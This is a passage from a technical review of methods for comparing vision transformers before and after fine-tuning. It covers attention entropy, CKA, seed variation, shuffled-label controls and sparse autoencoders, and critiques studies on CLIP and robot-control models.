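ΔM = 100 × (M_fine-tuned − M_base) / M_base

Dividing the change by the base model's value makes different measures easier to compare, but it exaggerates changes from small values. A rise in a region's share of attention from 0.01 to 0.02 is a 100% increase, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.41 is only a 2.5% increase, even though the share grows by 0.01 in both cases.

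Averaging over layers can also hide changes. If entropy rises by 10% in one layer and falls by 10% in another, the average change is zero. Xia therefore reports both the last layer and the average over all 12 layers. A plot with one value per layer is even better.

Averaging over heads can hide changes, because the average stays the same when two heads swap roles. Suppose one head splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between an animal's head and tail, while another splits it 0.2 to 0.8. If they swap roles during fine-tuning, the average map is (0.5, 0.5) before and after, but the total variation distance between each head's old and new maps is 0.6. Comparing heads by number is reasonable here because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights. If the two models had been trained separately, head 3 in one would have no particular relation to head 3 in the other.

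The order of averaging the heads and computing entropy also matters. Two heads that each put all their attention on a different patch have an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is 0. Their averaged map is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69. Xia computes each head's entropy first and then averages. A paper that averages the maps first will get higher entropy from the same model.

### Comparing internal vectors with CKA

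Attention can move between two patches of the same plain wall with little effect on what the receiving token collects. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) tests for changes in the vectors themselves. To compute it, run the same n images through both models and stack the vectors from one layer, for example the CLS tokens, into matrices X and Y with one row per image. Subtract each column's mean. The linear version, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found to work about as well as a more complex one, is

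CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every feature of one model and every feature of the other. If each model had only one feature, CKA would be their squared correlation. In general, it measures whether images that are similar according to one model are also similar according to the other. Rotating or reordering a model's features doesn't change the score, and neither does multiplying them all by the same number.

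CKA can be badly inflated when the probe set is small. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) approximates the score of two unrelated sets of random features. For two models with P features each and a probe set of n images, the approximation simplifies to P/(P + n + 1). With 768 features, that is 0.79 for 200 images and 0.07 for 10,000. A CKA of 0.8 on a small probe set may therefore indicate much less similarity than it seems to. Real features vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so their baseline is probably lower, though still above zero.

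Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA, which scores about zero for unrelated features, and a control that shuffles the order of one model's images. In their comparison of image models with one type of brain recording, standard CKA was the same whether or not the images matched. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) turn the shuffling into a general test. They shuffle many times and set the zero point near the top of the resulting scores. If a study reports the best match among many pairs of layers, they also take the best match in every shuffle, because the maximum of many chance scores is high.

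Shuffling gives the CKA to expect when there is no relationship, but a fine-tuned model should easily exceed that value because it starts with the base model's features. The CKA between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed is a more useful reference.

A low CKA score can also mislead. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove that moving a single image's vector far enough can sharply lower CKA. Suppose each model has one feature, with values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four images in the base model and 1, 2, 3 and 40 after fine-tuning. CKA falls from 1 to 0.64, although three of the four images didn't change. Davari and colleagues also lowered CKA substantially without noticeably changing a model's behaviour, partly because later layers can be insensitive to the direction in which vectors moved. CKA on CLS tokens also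 gives only one number for a whole layer, so it can't show which part of the image was involved.

### Several training seeds

Two fine-tuning runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models, because the seed determines the order of the images, the dropout masks and the initial weights of any new layers, such as a classifier. The difference between such runs is the noise floor for claims about what the model learned from the training data.

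In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. They found that equally accurate networks could make the same prediction with different attribution maps. These were small convolutional and fully connected networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning runs share their starting weights and probably vary less, but the variation may not be negligible and is worth measuring.

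The reference must include a comparison of the fine-tuned models with each other, because their maps can be equally far from the base map without having changed in the same way. Suppose the base map is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), one seed gives (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1). Both fine-tuned maps are 0.6 from the base in total variation, but they are also 0.6 from each other. Both runs moved attention away from the first patch, and only that part of the change replicates. Showing only the first seed's map could wrongly suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to look at the second patch.

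Numbers that summarise a whole probe set can vary much less. Across eight combinations of dataset and method in Xia's study, the standard deviation of the entropy change over three seeds was between 0.02 and 0.37 percentage points. A difference of half a percentage point between two methods could be real if the standard deviation is near 0.02 but noise if it is near 0.37. Each comparison therefore needs its own estimate of the variation between seeds, and three seeds give only a rough estimate.

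A model trained from scratch provides a reference point for a large change. In Ponnock's experiment, the fine-tuned model's maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 with the base model's, while those of a model with the same architecture trained from scratch scored 0.34. Fine-tuning therefore moved the maps most of the way from identical (1.0) to the level of a separately trained model, although the 0.34 is probably lowered because heads with the same number don't necessarily correspond across the two models.

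### Fine-tuning on scrambled targets

Repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds shows how much a result varies, but not which part of the training caused it. The new images, the learning rate and the number of steps can all change attention, regardless of what the model learns from the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues generally for testing findings against explicit alternatives, because standard methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. For fine-tuning, a good alternative is a model trained in the same way on the same images, but with the labels shuffled among them.

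*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, published in April 2026, used this control. It fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 to make its rollout maps resemble maps of where people looked. The data came from SALICON, a set of 10,000 training and 5,000 validation photographs in which mouse movements stand in for eye movements. There were three models:

- Model A was the unchanged base model.
- Model B trained on each photograph with its own gaze map.
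- Model C trained on the same photographs and the same gaze maps, but each photograph had a map that belonged to another one.

Only the attention blocks' weights, about a third of the total, could change. The training loss gave equal weight to two penalties, one for differences between the model's rollout map and the gaze map and one for changes to the final CLS token.

The study then measured three properties of the maps. The two differences in the table are differences in attention per unit of area, so a large object doesn't score higher just because it covers more patches.

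| | A: base | C: shuffled gaze | B: matched gaze | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 |
| Animate minus inanimate objects | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Small minus large objects | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 | 0.030 |

Fine-tuning on shuffled gaze (model C) produced a bit over a quarter of the fall in entropy seen between models A and B, about half of the increase in the preference for animate objects and about two-fifths of the shift toward small ones. Without model C, one would credit the whole difference between A and B to human gaze. Shuffling preserves the average gaze map, including people's tendency to look near the middle of a photograph, so model C could learn that tendency. Extra training and general gaze habits therefore don't fully explain the difference between A and B, and the rest depends on matching each gaze map to its photograph.

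The control doesn't rule out chance differences between training runs, because the study reports only one run of each model and one shuffle. Its very small p-values come from comparing thousands of images between these particular models. Some of its tests also don't directly measure the change in preference for animate over inanimate objects. Attention on animate objects was significantly higher in model B than in model A (0.36 compared with 0.33), but attention on inanimate objects rose by about as much (from 0.30 to 0.33). The preference itself increased by only 0.008, and the study reports no direct test of this increase.

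The maps also changed because one term of the loss rewarded changing them, while the other rewarded keeping the output the same. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed almost the same. This is good evidence that training can change a rollout map in a chosen way, but it is no evidence that the model came to rely more on small objects or animals.

In ordinary classification, the equivalent control shuffles the class labels. This control is harder to interpret, because a model can't learn a general rule from random labels. It keeps making large errors, which may change its weights more than the real task would. Choosing checkpoints where the weights have changed by similar amounts makes the control fairer.

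### The spread between images

Even a consistent average effect can be absent or reversed in a single image. In the gaze study, entropy fell by an average of 0.043 bits from model A to model B, with a standardised effect of 0.88. The change therefore had a standard deviation of about 0.049 bits across images (0.043 / 0.88). If the changes are roughly normally distributed, entropy rose in about one image in five. The average over 5,000 images is extremely precise, but a pair of heatmaps from one image is weak evidence in either direction.

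For any measure, one can compute the change for each image and report the mean, the standard deviation and the share of images that changed in the expected direction. Because both models process the same images, differences between easy and cluttered scenes largely cancel. Resampling the images with replacement a few thousand times gives a confidence interval for the mean change.

The choice of probe set may matter less than the seed. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026), average entropy varied by only 0.05% to 0.06% across five balanced subsets of the satellite images. Most of the variation between seeds in Xia's other study was larger. Adding images to the probe set can't make up for having only one training run.

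### Errors that make a pair of heatmaps worthless

- Someone chose the image because the maps looked right. Since one image in five can go against a clear average, a search through a few dozen photographs will usually find a striking example of either direction.
- Each map has its own colour scale. A peak that fell from 0.30 to 0.05 is then equally bright in both.
- The "before" model is not the real parent. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested six published classifiers that all go by the name ViT-B/16. They applied each model's classifier to its patch tokens and mapped the score of the correct class. In five models, the object scored higher than the background in over 98% of images. In the sixth, which used a different optimisation method in training, it did so in 6.4%. These are not attention maps, but they show how a mix-up between parents could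 look like a complete reversal caused by fine-tuning.
- An outlier token moved. In the example with an outlier at 0.40, suppose it jumps from one background patch to another and nothing else changes. The cosine similarity between the maps falls to 0.05 and the total variation is 0.40, although every object patch has the same weight as before. Masking both positions in both maps makes the maps identical.
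- The models received different inputs. At 384 by 384 pixels, a model with 16-pixel patches has 576 of them instead of 196, which raises the maximum entropy from 5.28 to 6.36 nats. Attention can then appear to have broadened because the grid is finer.
- There is only one fine-tuned model and no control. The pair may accurately show how two sets of weights differ on one image, but it can't show that the training data caused the difference.

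## What attention changes reveal about fine-tuned image encoders

Fine-tuning usually changes an image encoder's attention, sometimes in a consistent direction. It is harder to tell whether the change indicates anything else about the model. Xia's two CLIP studies provide the best evidence on this because they use several seeds and compare the attention changes with a separate measure of the model's behaviour.

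### Broader attention and better retention

Fine-tuning CLIP on one task usually lowers its zero-shot accuracy, which is its accuracy on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Xia asked whether changes in attention track this drop in accuracy.

For the April 2026 study, Xia fine-tuned 80 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32, one for each combination of two tasks, two methods, four learning rates and five seeds. The tasks were recognising land use in EuroSAT satellite images and breeds in Oxford-IIIT Pets photographs, and the methods were full fine-tuning and rank-8 LoRA. Xia then measured how much the entropy of the CLS token's attention had changed and tested each encoder on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The base model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 60.2%.

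| Task and method | Average entropy change | Average CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, full fine-tuning | −0.47% | 11.3% |
| EuroSAT, LoRA | +1.18% | 45.1% |
| Pets, full fine-tuning | −2.32% | 8.5% |
| Pets, LoRA | −0.33% | 58.0% |

Runs with broader attention, measured by entropy, tended to keep more zero-shot accuracy, with a correlation of 0.61 on EuroSAT and 0.90 on Pets. Entropy was less closely related to accuracy on the fine-tuning task (−0.14 on EuroSAT and −0.43 on Pets).

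These correlations pool runs from full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full fine-tuning gave narrower attention and lower zero-shot accuracy than LoRA, and this difference alone could produce a strong correlation, even if entropy did not predict zero-shot accuracy within either method. Some of the LoRA runs had also barely learned the task. At the lowest learning rate, LoRA reached only 19.1% on Pets, which probably explains why its attention and zero-shot accuracy hardly changed.

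LoRA's advantage holds without those runs. At the highest learning rate, LoRA reached 91.9% on Pets and 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while the best full fine-tuning setting reached 91.2% and 5.0%.

Testing whether broad attention itself reduces forgetting requires deliberately broadening it and measuring the effect. In full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, Xia added penalties for narrow attention. The best penalty changed the entropy shift from −0.14% to +0.86%, while task accuracy stayed at 99.3%. But Xia doesn't report zero-shot accuracy for these runs, so it's unclear whether the broader attention reduced forgetting.

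### The same attention change, different forgetting

In November 2026, Xia published a second study that limits the earlier finding. It had 48 core runs on the same two tasks, with three seeds and six epochs of training instead of 20 or 30. After settling the analysis, Xia added 48 held-out runs on two new tasks, recognising textures (DTD) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The outcome measure was retention, the percentage of the base model's zero-shot accuracy that remained after fine-tuning.

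Across the core runs, retention had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the signed change in entropy, but 0.96 with CKA, which compares the model's internal vectors with the base model's. The correlations were almost the same in the held-out runs, at 0.31 and 0.95.

The table shows the learning rate with the best validation accuracy for each task and method, averaged over three seeds.

| Task and method | Task accuracy | Entropy change | CKA | CIFAR-100 retention |
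|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, full | 97.2% | +0.99% | 0.80 | 41.2% |
| EuroSAT, LoRA | 95.2% | +0.98% | 0.90 | 86.4% |
| Pets, full | 88.3% | −1.90% | 0.68 | 21.8% |
| Pets, LoRA | 89.9% | −0.35% | 0.94 | 97.7% |
| Textures, full | 71.8% | +1.87% | 0.74 | 21.4% |
| Textures, LoRA | 71.2% | +0.86% | 0.95 | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs, full | 94.6% | −5.96% | 0.71 | 7.0% |
| Traffic signs, LoRA | 80.8% | −2.52% | 0.88 | 67.2% |

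On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning and LoRA changed attention entropy by almost the same amount, but LoRA retained more than twice as much zero-shot accuracy. Comparing the two models by attention entropy alone would have missed this difference.

The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was much smaller on photographs of food than on CIFAR-100. On the food photographs, the fully fine-tuned EuroSAT model retained 83.6% of the base model's accuracy, and the LoRA model retained 99.0%.

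Entropy is more informative when the task and method stay the same and only the learning rate and seed vary. Within such groups, the absolute value of its correlation with retention averaged 0.86, the highest of any signal. But the sign of each correlation can be found only by measuring retention. When the sign was fixed in advance, the average fell to 0.39, compared with 0.79 for CKA. Xia therefore recommends entropy only for monitoring a single configuration, after one or two runs have shown whether entropy rises or falls with stronger adaptation.

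### Why attention broadens on some tasks and narrows on others

The overall entropy change is an average over CLIP's 12 layers, so it can be split into contributions from layers 1 to 6 and layers 7 to 12. The later layers' contribution had the same sign as the overall change in all 48 core runs and typically made up 93% of it. The earlier layers' contribution had the same sign in only 27 runs, about as many as expected by chance. The last layer can change far more than the average. Full fine-tuning on Pets at the highest learning rate lowered the last layer's entropy by 18.5%, while entropy in each of the first four layers stayed within 1.8% of its original value.

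Xia attributes this change to how the evidence is laid out in the image. Land use in EuroSAT is visible as a texture across the whole satellite image, so attention spreads out, while identifying a breed in Pets depends on one animal, so attention narrows. Attention in the later layers broadened in seven of the eight combinations of method and learning rate for EuroSAT, and in none of the eight for Pets.

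Xia stated this explanation before the held-out runs. It predicted that attention would broaden for textures and narrow for traffic signs. Attention broadened in seven of eight combinations for textures and in none for traffic signs.

A successful prediction is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the results afterwards, but this one covers only two datasets, and random guessing would get both directions right one time in four. The datasets also differ in many ways besides the layout of the evidence. On ViT-B/16, which divides the image into smaller patches, the pattern was weaker. The later layers broadened in five of six combinations for EuroSAT, but there was no consistent direction for Pets, where they broadened in three of six.

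The strength of the training also affects whether entropy rises or falls. With full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, entropy rose by 1.5% at the lowest learning rate and fell by 2.3% at the highest. Longer training may have a similar effect. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, entropy rose by 0.99% in the November study but fell by 0.14% in Xia's earlier experiments with 20 epochs, although the two setups also differed in other ways. The breadth of attention is therefore not a general sign of whether a model is healthy or damaged.

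### The size of the change without its sign

If the direction of the entropy change is unreliable, one can use only its size. This worked much better in Xia's November study. The correlation between the unsigned change and retention was −0.84 for the core runs and −0.73 for the held-out runs, so larger changes usually went with more forgetting.

Choosing a model is a harder test than ranking a mixed set of runs. Xia took the EuroSAT runs whose validation accuracy was within two percentage points of the best and used each signal to pick the one expected to forget least:

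| Method of choosing | Retention of the chosen run |
|---|---|
| Smallest unsigned entropy change | 24.0% |
| Random choice (expected value) | 41.2% |
| Highest CKA | 50.1% |
| Smallest change in the output vectors | 56.9% |

The unsigned change did worse than chance, probably because opposite effects can cancel. As the learning rate rises, full fine-tuning on EuroSAT shifts from broadening attention to narrowing it, so at some point the average change is close to zero even though the model has changed a lot. Average retention was 22.3% at 3 × 10⁻⁵, a learning rate between those that clearly broadened attention and the one that clearly narrowed it. The chosen run, with 24.0%, may well have used this learning rate.

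The unsigned change didn't always fail. On textures, it picked the same run as CKA. After a single epoch, it also ranked the held-out runs as well as CKA did (correlations of −0.94 and 0.94), perhaps because fewer runs had by then switched from broadening to narrowing.

### How much the CKA result shows

CKA needs only a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task. Its value after the first epoch predicted final retention as well as its value at the end of training (0.959 and 0.960). Xia attributes this to the training schedule, which reaches its highest learning rate in the first epoch. The typical run made 40% of its total weight change in that epoch, and the ranking of the runs hardly changed afterwards. A slower schedule might make the first-epoch value less predictive.

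CKA also has a built-in advantage over attention because Xia computed it on CLS tokens, and CLIP makes its zero-shot predictions from the final CLS token. This closeness to the output probably explains only part of the result, since the correlation with retention was still 0.92 when Xia used only the first four layers.

Resampling the 16 combinations of task, method and learning rate clearly separated CKA from the signed entropy change, but not from the change in the output vectors or the size of the weight change, so the data do not show that CKA is the best signal. The small probe sets probably inflate the CKA values, though this matters less when comparing runs measured on the same images.

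All of these results are correlations from one family of models, four tasks and short training. Xia also averaged the weights of fully fine-tuned EuroSAT models with those of the base model, which raised retention from 43.9% to 90.8% and left task accuracy at 94.5%. Partly undoing the weight changes therefore restores the lost ability, but this doesn't prove that the change in attention caused the loss, because averaging alters everything else in the model too.

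Attention can also change while accuracy stays the same. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, the model trained on gaze data kept its accuracy even on artificially corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a test with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

### Sparse autoencoders

Entropy and CKA each reduce a change to one number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to list what a model's vectors contain, so that researchers can compare the contents. It is a small network that someone trains on the vectors from one layer of a model whose weights stay fixed. For a vector x, it computes

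z = ReLU(W_e x + b)

x̂ = W_d z + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z is usually much longer than x, and training makes most of its entries zero. Each column of W_d is a direction in the model's vector space, and x̂ rebuilds x by adding up the directions with nonzero entries in z. Researchers call each direction, with its entry in z, a feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_k|

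where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises large entries in z.

Suppose an SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and x is (1.2, 1.6). The SAE could rebuild x exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2.0 times the third. The entries of z add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2.0 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the second, which uses a single feature. Other versions of the method keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

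Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an SAE with 49,152 features on CLIP's tokens. One feature responded to hens and another to the word "milk" written in an image. The SAE processes each patch's token separately, so a feature's activations can form a heatmap. Unlike an attention map, this heatmap is tied to a particular kind of content, though a patch's token in a late layer may contain information from elsewhere in the image.

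### A vision transformer trained on blurred images

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, combined attention entropy with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 photographs with added blur or noise, training a separate model for each of three strengths. On new blurred photographs, accuracy rose from 64.9% for the base model to 75.3% for the model trained on the strongest blur. Training on blur hardly helped with noise, and vice versa.

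For each model and layer, the paper averaged attention entropy over all heads and tokens and plotted the difference between clean and blurred versions of the same images. The curves for the base model and the blur-trained models differed, but the paper interprets them inconsistently. If the entropy is 4.0 nats on the clean image and 3.8 on the blurred one, blur has concentrated the attention. The difference is then +0.2 for clean minus blurred and −0.2 for blurred minus clean.

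Gao and colleagues interpret negative values in the early layers as more concentrated attention on the blurred images, which is right only if the graph shows blurred minus clean. But they also infer from the base model's values, which are the highest, that its entropy on blurred images is lower. That is right only if the graph shows clean minus blurred.

Blurred minus clean seems more likely, because it also fits their conclusion that training on blur may help a model focus on specific patches. On that reading, blur spread out the base model's attention in the later layers, and fine-tuning reduced this effect. But a smaller difference doesn't prove that attention on blurred images became more focused. If entropy on clean images rises from 4.0 to 4.1 while entropy on blurred images stays at 4.2, the difference halves even though the model attends to blurred images as broadly as before.

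Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on the output of the second-to-last layer. For each patch, they computed the cosine similarity between the SAE's activations on the clean image and its corrupted version. The distribution of these similarities was nearly identical for the base model and the model trained on the strongest blur. They suggest that the gain in accuracy may not be closely tied to fundamental differences in what the model represents.

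The test can't establish this because it never compares the two models' features with each other. Suppose the base model's activations for four features are (1, 0, 0, 0) on a clean patch and (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) on the blurred one, a similarity of 0.8. After fine-tuning, the activations could be (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6). The similarity would still be 0.8, although the two models have no active features in common.

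Another of their results suggests that something did change inside the model. They applied the classifier to the CLS token after each layer and found that, on corrupted images, the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may have changed the classifier as well as the CLS token, so this result isn't conclusive either.

### Comparing the features of two models

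Training one SAE on each model and comparing the SAEs' features would not be enough, because two SAEs can differ greatly even if the model has not changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same layer of the same language model with different random seeds. In one case with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds.

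Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, found a similar problem in the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, where many features of one sparse autoencoder had no working counterpart in another. Li paired features by how closely their directions agreed, removed a feature from the encoder's vectors, and separately removed its partner. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the encoder's output differed by no more than half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of features. None passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the matches are meaningful.

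Using one SAE for both models avoids the problem. Lim and colleagues did this for CLIP and a version adapted with MaPLe, a method that adds trainable tokens to the input and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. They counted the features that were highly active for each class before and after adaptation. For the ImageNet classes used in the adaptation, an average of 11.05 features per class were highly active in both models, 0.02 only before adaptation and 0.12 only after. They conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing features to the right classes. EuroSAT was the main exception, with 6.9 shared features, 0.5 lost and 4.1 new.

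Updating the weights can have a much larger effect. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an SAE on the base model's image vectors and applied it to several fine-tuned versions:

| Model | CKA with base | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | Base features still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% |
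| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% |
| Average of base and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the vectors | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% |

The SAE results don't establish that ordinary fine-tuning erased about 80% of the semantic concepts, as Morelli and colleagues say it did. The unexplained variance was above 1, which means that the SAE reconstructed the new vectors worse than a vector of zeros would, so it can't reliably list what they contain. Some of the missing information may still be encoded along other directions. The low CKA is better evidence of a major change, since it doesn't depend on the SAE and wouldn't fall if fine-tuning had merely rotated the vectors.

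In the last row, the CKA score rounds to 1.00, yet a third of the features are different. Either CKA missed meaningful changes or small changes altered which features the SAE kept. The second is possible because this SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active features, so a slight shift can replace one feature with another of almost equal strength.

Gao and colleagues could still be right that their model's features hardly changed, because the model had already learned from a million ImageNet photographs and they fine-tuned it on only 10,000 more of the same kind. A direct test would be to run the base model's SAE on both models and report how well it reconstructs each one's vectors.

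### Expert boxes on photographs of churches

*Do Self-Supervised Vision Models Learn What Experts See?*, an unpublished project report by Choy and Leong from the National University of Singapore, tests whether fine-tuning moves attention toward the evidence an expert would use. They compared attention maps with 631 boxes that experts had drawn around architectural features in 139 photographs of churches from the WikiChurches collection. They fine-tuned the models to recognise architectural styles on other photographs from that collection.

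The comparison covered four versions of each model: the frozen base model, a linear probe (a new classifier on a frozen encoder), LoRA and full fine-tuning. The main score is the overlap between the brightest 10% of the map and the boxes, divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1.

Full fine-tuning raised the score of CLIP's last layer from 0.018 to 0.075, the largest gain of any model. The score of SigLIP, a related model, rose from 0.036 to 0.062, while those of DINOv2 and DINOv3 hardly changed. DINOv3's frozen maps already scored 0.133, higher than CLIP's maps after fine-tuning.

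The CLIP result looks less impressive when compared with the model's other layers. The frozen model's first layer scored 0.049, so the last layer started from an unusually low point. *Teaching Matters* found that the middle and late layers of CLIP and of label-trained models tend to show sparse, repeating patterns with no apparent spatial meaning. Fine-tuning could raise the score just by weakening these patterns, even if the model relied on the same parts of the building before and after.

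Choy and Leong compare their other measures with simple baselines, such as a random map and a map with a bright centre, but give no baseline for the overlap score. If the boxes covered 5% of an image, choosing 10% of its pixels at random would score about 0.034. CLIP's frozen last layer would then have scored below chance, and the fine-tuned one about twice as high as chance.

The gain also varied by architectural style. CLIP's score rose by 0.079 on Gothic churches and 0.066 on Romanesque ones, but by only 0.014 on Renaissance and 0.013 on Baroque churches. Choy and Leong suggest that text on the web describes Gothic and Romanesque features more often, which would help a model trained on captions. A simpler explanation may be that attention had a larger area to overlap, because the experts drew more boxes on those images, averaging between 4.2 and 5.9 compared with 1.8 for Baroque.

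Individual heads also changed. In CLIP's last layer, the best head scored 0.034 before fine-tuning, 0.084 after LoRA and 0.105 after full fine-tuning, and it was a different head each time. In DINOv3, the same head in the second-to-last layer stayed the best throughout. Comparing only one CLIP head before and after fine-tuning could therefore miss most of the improvement. Choosing the best head separately for each version somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the heads were chosen and scored on the same 139 images.

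Choy and Leong treat the linear probe, which produced exactly zero change, as a control. The change has to be zero because the probe leaves the encoder's weights alone, so a model trained on shuffled style labels would be a better control. The study measures only plausibility, because it never hides the marked features to see whether the predicted style changes.

### Marks of earlier training

The stability of the DINO models fits earlier evidence that pretraining affects attention in ways that persist through later training. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) compared two small vision transformers trained to classify ImageNet photographs. One was first pretrained with masked autoencoding (MAE), which hides most of an image and trains the model to reconstruct the hidden parts, and the other started from random weights.

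The study measured attention entropy and attention distance, the attention-weighted average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to. If a patch splits its attention equally between itself and a patch four positions away, its attention distance is 2. The two models were mostly alike, but in the middle layers the one pretrained with MAE had more local and concentrated attention.

*An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) reports the same comparison and adds a model pretrained with MoCo-v3, which learns by matching different views of an image. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the MoCo-v3 model still had broader attention in the middle layers than the MAE model. Two models fine-tuned on the same data can therefore have different attention maps because they were pretrained differently.

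Attention maps in *GTA* (2024) suggest that fine-tuning on a small dataset can also degrade a vision transformer's rich representations. Keeping the attention close to that of the original model improved accuracy on five benchmarks, especially with few training images.

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, studied such marks more systematically. They started from one ViT-B/16 and trained one copy to classify 200 kinds of birds and another to help write captions for the same photographs. They then fine-tuned both copies to classify the birds under identical settings, and repeated the experiment with three seeds. For rollout maps, the results were:

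| | Class labels first | Captions first |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 85.7% | 84.7% |
| Share of the map on the background | 61.2% | 56.4% |
| Area under the curve, brightest patches removed first | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| Area under the curve, darkest patches removed first | 0.782 | 0.714 |

The caption-trained model's map put less weight on the background in every seed. A similar experiment with photographs of pets gave the same result. In a larger model, though, the difference in the bird maps almost disappeared (68.7% and 68.0%).

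Kibria and Lafond also conclude that the caption-trained model depends more on the regions its map highlights, because its confidence falls faster when they remove the brightest patches. But its confidence also falls faster when they remove the darkest patches, so it may just be more sensitive to any missing patches.

The gap between the two areas, where larger is better, partly corrects for this. For birds, the gap is 0.66 for the model trained on labels and 0.62 for the one trained on captions, which reverses the conclusion. For pets, the gaps are 0.47 and 0.49, slightly favouring captions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the earlier training changed where the rollout maps are bright, but its masking results don't consistently show that training on captions made the maps more faithful.

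## Before-and-after maps in fine-tuned vision-language and robot models

Vision-language models, and the robot-control models built from them, have more parts than CLIP that fine-tuning can change. Researchers often judge the change from a few heatmaps. Four papers show the range of claims. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model to control a robot blurs the model's attention. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised attention to the image by up to about 10% in some layers. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) uses maps to explain how three models learned to solve visual puzzles. *Don't Judge Before You CLIP* (Zalcher, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) shows CLIP's attention moving to emotionally important parts of photographs.

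The table lists what each paper reports about its maps.

| | Models | Layers | Images | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kachaev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, and OpenVLA with and without an alignment loss | 14–24 | Not stated | None | Same fine-tuning without the alignment loss |
| Li and colleagues | One unnamed model, before and after training | 0–27 | 1,000 or 50 | A distance, given as signed percentages | None |
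| Vompa and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, Phi 3.5 and Pixtral 12B, before and after LoRA | Several, including the final ones | Not stated | None | LoRA without an extra loss |
| Zalcher and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14, before and after LoRA | Those with the most influential heads | A few, chosen for large effects | None | None for the change in attention |

### A robot model without its parent

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot. OpenVLA, a widely used example, is a vision-language model called PrismaticVLM that was trained further on robot data. Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA with LoRA on 1,400 demonstrations of a robot arm moving objects.

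The paper then shows attention maps for questions such as whether the model could see a hamburger. Qwen2.5-VL's maps were bright on the object, while OpenVLA's spread into the background and onto other objects. The paper calls this spread an attention sink, although diffuse attention is a different pattern. It concludes that action training damaged the model's attention.

But OpenVLA was fine-tuned from PrismaticVLM, not Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL has a different image encoder, language model and training data, so the two models' attention maps could have differed just as much before OpenVLA was trained on robot data. A fair comparison needs maps from PrismaticVLM. The paper uses PrismaticVLM in two other comparisons but shows no attention maps from it.

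The claim that a new loss restored the attention has better support. During fine-tuning, this loss rewards OpenVLA for keeping its patch vectors similar to those of a separate image encoder, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed:

L = L_action − (λ/k) Σ cos(P(h_j), z_j)

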